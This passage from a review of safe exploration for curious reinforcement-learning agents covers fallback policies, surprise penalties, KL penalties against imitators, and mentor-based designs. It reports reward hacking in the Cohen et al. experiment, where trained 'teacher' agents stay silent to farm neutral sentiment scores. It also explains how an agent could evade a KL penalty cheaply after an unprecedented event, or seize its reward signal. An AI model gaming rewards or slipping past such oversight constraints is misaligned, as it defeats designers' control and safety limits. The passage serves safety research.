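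*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) trains a cautious fallback policy on data from a simulator or old recordings. Its system, SOOPER, adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the task reward. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and the fallback then takes over. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback acts instead. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5.

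The agent can still try dangerous actions inside its learned model of the world. A simulated episode ends whenever the fallback would have stepped in, and the agent then gets only the reward the fallback could reliably earn. This teaches the agent to avoid triggering the fallback when a safe alternative would earn more reward.

Wendl and colleagues recorded the highest cost at any point in training, a stricter test than the cost at the end. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks, but at least one of the three rival methods, which included the adjustable penalty weight, did not. The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car to get past three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car eventually received about twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

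These results show that a curious agent can learn safely when it has a good fallback. The experiments compare whole algorithms, so they don't show how much harm the curiosity bonus would have added without a limit.

Vignola and colleagues replace the bonus with a requirement that the agent collect a minimum amount of information. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this minimum, the agent has no reason to explore further. This seems a promising way to reduce drift, because once the minimum is met, extra surprise adds nothing to the agent's reward and can't compensate for harm.

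### Treating surprise as a warning

Some systems use unpredictability as a reason for caution. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), curiosity is the error in predicting the next state, as in many curiosity bonuses, but a larger error lowers the threshold at which a safety system intervenes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an intrinsic cost because agents tend to underestimate the cost of their actions. On one set of simulated robot tasks, its agents never exceeded the cost limit during training. The extra cost has to target the right situations, since adding a flat 5 to every estimate led to more violations than adding 3.

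*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that a penalty for surprise helps only when surprise almost always coincides with bad outcomes on the routes the agent actually takes. Times Square is full of unpredictable movement, but a car can usually get through it safely, so a strong penalty for surprise would cause pointless detours. The penalty therefore helps under much the same condition that makes a surprise bonus risky.

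### Where a KL penalty is weakest

A designer who can't list every kind of harm might instead keep the agent's behaviour close to that of people who avoid harm. A KL penalty seems well suited to this, because it becomes infinite if the agent might do something the reference model never would.

In practice, the reference model only imitates the trusted people. Suppose they never open a certain private file, but the imitation opens it 1% of the time. By the standard measure of imitation, the model is off by only 0.015 bits. A policy that also opens the file 1% of the time receives no penalty, although its penalty would be infinite if measured against the trusted people themselves.

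In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be serious even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator is Bayesian. It considers every hypothesis about the trusted people that a computer could calculate, and gives more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and let $K$ stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. Once $E$ happens, some policy $\pi$ earns more than any chosen level of reward $v$ below the maximum, at a total KL cost against the imitator $\xi$ of at most about

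$$K(U) + K(E) + K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr) + \text{constant},$$

where $U$ is the rule that calculates reward and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the people with an altered copy. The copy makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts that the people will pursue reward whatever the consequences. Since $E$ has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. The copy's only disadvantage is its longer program. If it needs 20 extra bits, the imitator must give the altered copies about a millionth as much weight as the originals. The total penalty for a policy that starts pursuing reward after $E$ is then at most about 20 bits. Most of this penalty comes at the switch, because the imitator soon assigns high probability to further reward-seeking, and the bound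 doesn't grow with the number of actions.

More training data raises the bound only because simple events have already occurred in it, so the next unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The theorem shows that a low-penalty policy exists, but not that training would find it. The result also matters only if high reward is bad, as it would be if the agent could get it by seizing control of its own reward signal.

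To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference model and the agent's conversation partner. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. Each conversation ran for 256 tokens. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

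The teachers learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent teacher can collect many of these rewards in one conversation. With the larger budget, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted silence and further ones used little of it. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget.

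A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even that share of real conversations. In comparisons scored by GPT-3.5, the unmodified model was rated better than the trained teachers 85% of the time at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger.

A silent teacher breaks the task's rules but is hardly dangerous. The experiment rewarded cheerful replies, not surprise, and the trained teachers were more predictable than the original model. The experiment also didn't depend on an unprecedented event, but it supports one part of the argument, that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unwanted behaviour for a small, mostly one-off penalty.

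Neither the theorem nor the experiment includes a reward for novelty, so applying them to surprise objectives is an inference. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for causing unprecedented events, which an ordinary agent has to wait for. The bonus therefore leads the agent towards situations where the imitator has the least evidence about what people would do and the KL penalty constrains the agent least. If this is right, a penalty that looks adequate in tests on familiar tasks could fail once the designer adds the bonus.

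However, real reference models don't always become less certain in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks trained to copy expert movements became almost certain of a single action, often a poor one, in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. For the bell-shaped distributions they used, the main part of the penalty is the squared distance from the predicted action divided by twice the variance. A departure of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty when the standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 when it is 0.01. This made the penalty too strong in new situations, and it pulled the agent towards the network's poor predictions.

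The proposed remedy was a reference policy that becomes less certain further from the demonstrations, and agents learned much better with it. But the added uncertainty also weakens the penalty in unfamiliar settings, so it may remove some accidental protection. Researchers could check which problem a given language model has by measuring the KL penalty for the same misbehaviour in familiar and unfamiliar settings.

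### Handing control to someone else

Another option is to let the agent be curious but have someone else do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues, who proved that certain exploring agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, designed an agent called Mentee that works this way. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward according to its current beliefs. When it explores, a mentor chooses the action. The probability of handing over after a history $h$ is

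$$\beta(h) = \sum_{m\ge 1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}(h)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is how much Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, measured as Bayesian surprise about both the environment and the mentor. The parameter $\eta$ now sets how readily Mentee hands over control. The fractions in front add up to 1, which keeps $\beta$ a valid probability. So expected surprise determines when Mentee asks for a demonstration, but it never increases the reward for Mentee's own actions.

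Mentee has two guarantees: its probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The first holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, and handing over at a steady rate forever would require an infinite amount. Neither guarantee rules out disaster, since Mentee could still enter a trap because of a mistaken belief while pursuing reward.

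The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and some other squares gave rewards. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. One of these, Inq, decides when to explore in nearly the same way as Mentee. This suggests that similar curiosity can be much less dangerous when a knowledgeable mentor does the exploring, although few real mentors know where all the traps are.

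An imitator can ask for help too. The paper on KL penalties recommends an earlier design by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses $\mathcal{M}^\alpha$ about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h) = \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\alpha}\nu(a\mid h).$$

Suppose one hypothesis assigns a 90% probability to a driver braking and 10% to swerving, and another assigns 70% and 30%. The imitator brakes 70% of the time, swerves 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 20%. If any plausible hypothesis assigns zero probability to the driver mounting the pavement, the imitator never mounts it.

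This closes the loophole in the theorem. The true description of the trusted person stays in the set with high probability, and when it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than that person would. A KL penalty measured against the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured against the person.

### What supervision costs

Mentee handed over on about 6.7% of steps. At that rate, a robot making one decision per second would need its supervisor to make about 1,900 decisions in eight hours. The help-seeking imitator's guarantee is that the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum. A probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies this and would produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. A novelty bonus would probably increase the number of requests, because plausible hypotheses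 disagree most in unfamiliar situations.

Staying close to a mentor also limits what the agent can achieve. Mentee may surpass its mentor, as it did on the grid, but it is not guaranteed to. Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a system more capable than people.

Neither design is practical to run exactly. In the grid test, the agent had to use a simplified set of beliefs and planned only six steps ahead. Nobody has tested the help-seeking imitator as a reference for a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate it well. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. SOOPER's fallback policy is much cheaper than a human supervisor,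 but someone must first make sure it is safe.

### Paying for progress

A designer could also reward an agent for how quickly its uncertainty falls, much as Schmidhuber's early curiosity bonus did. Such an agent would not be drawn to television static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes evidence that people are also motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself.

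Rewarding learning progress can still encourage harm, because dangerous things are often easy to learn about. If a robot's error in predicting how a glass shatters falls from 10 to 2 over fifty drops, the robot earns reward for breaking fifty glasses. The reward then fades, but that helps only if the harm is small enough to tolerate repeatedly. *ActSafe* offers some evidence that removing noise from the reward isn't enough. Its intrinsic reward covers only what the model could still learn, yet the version without worst-case planning broke the safety limits.

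Combining curiosity with another motive may help a little. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) paired a reward for information with one for empowerment, or influence over what happens next. This improved the balance between exploration and safety in a simple table-based agent, but helped a neural-network agent less. Empowerment gives an agent a reason to avoid falling down a shaft, where it would have little influence, but no reason to avoid pushing someone else in.
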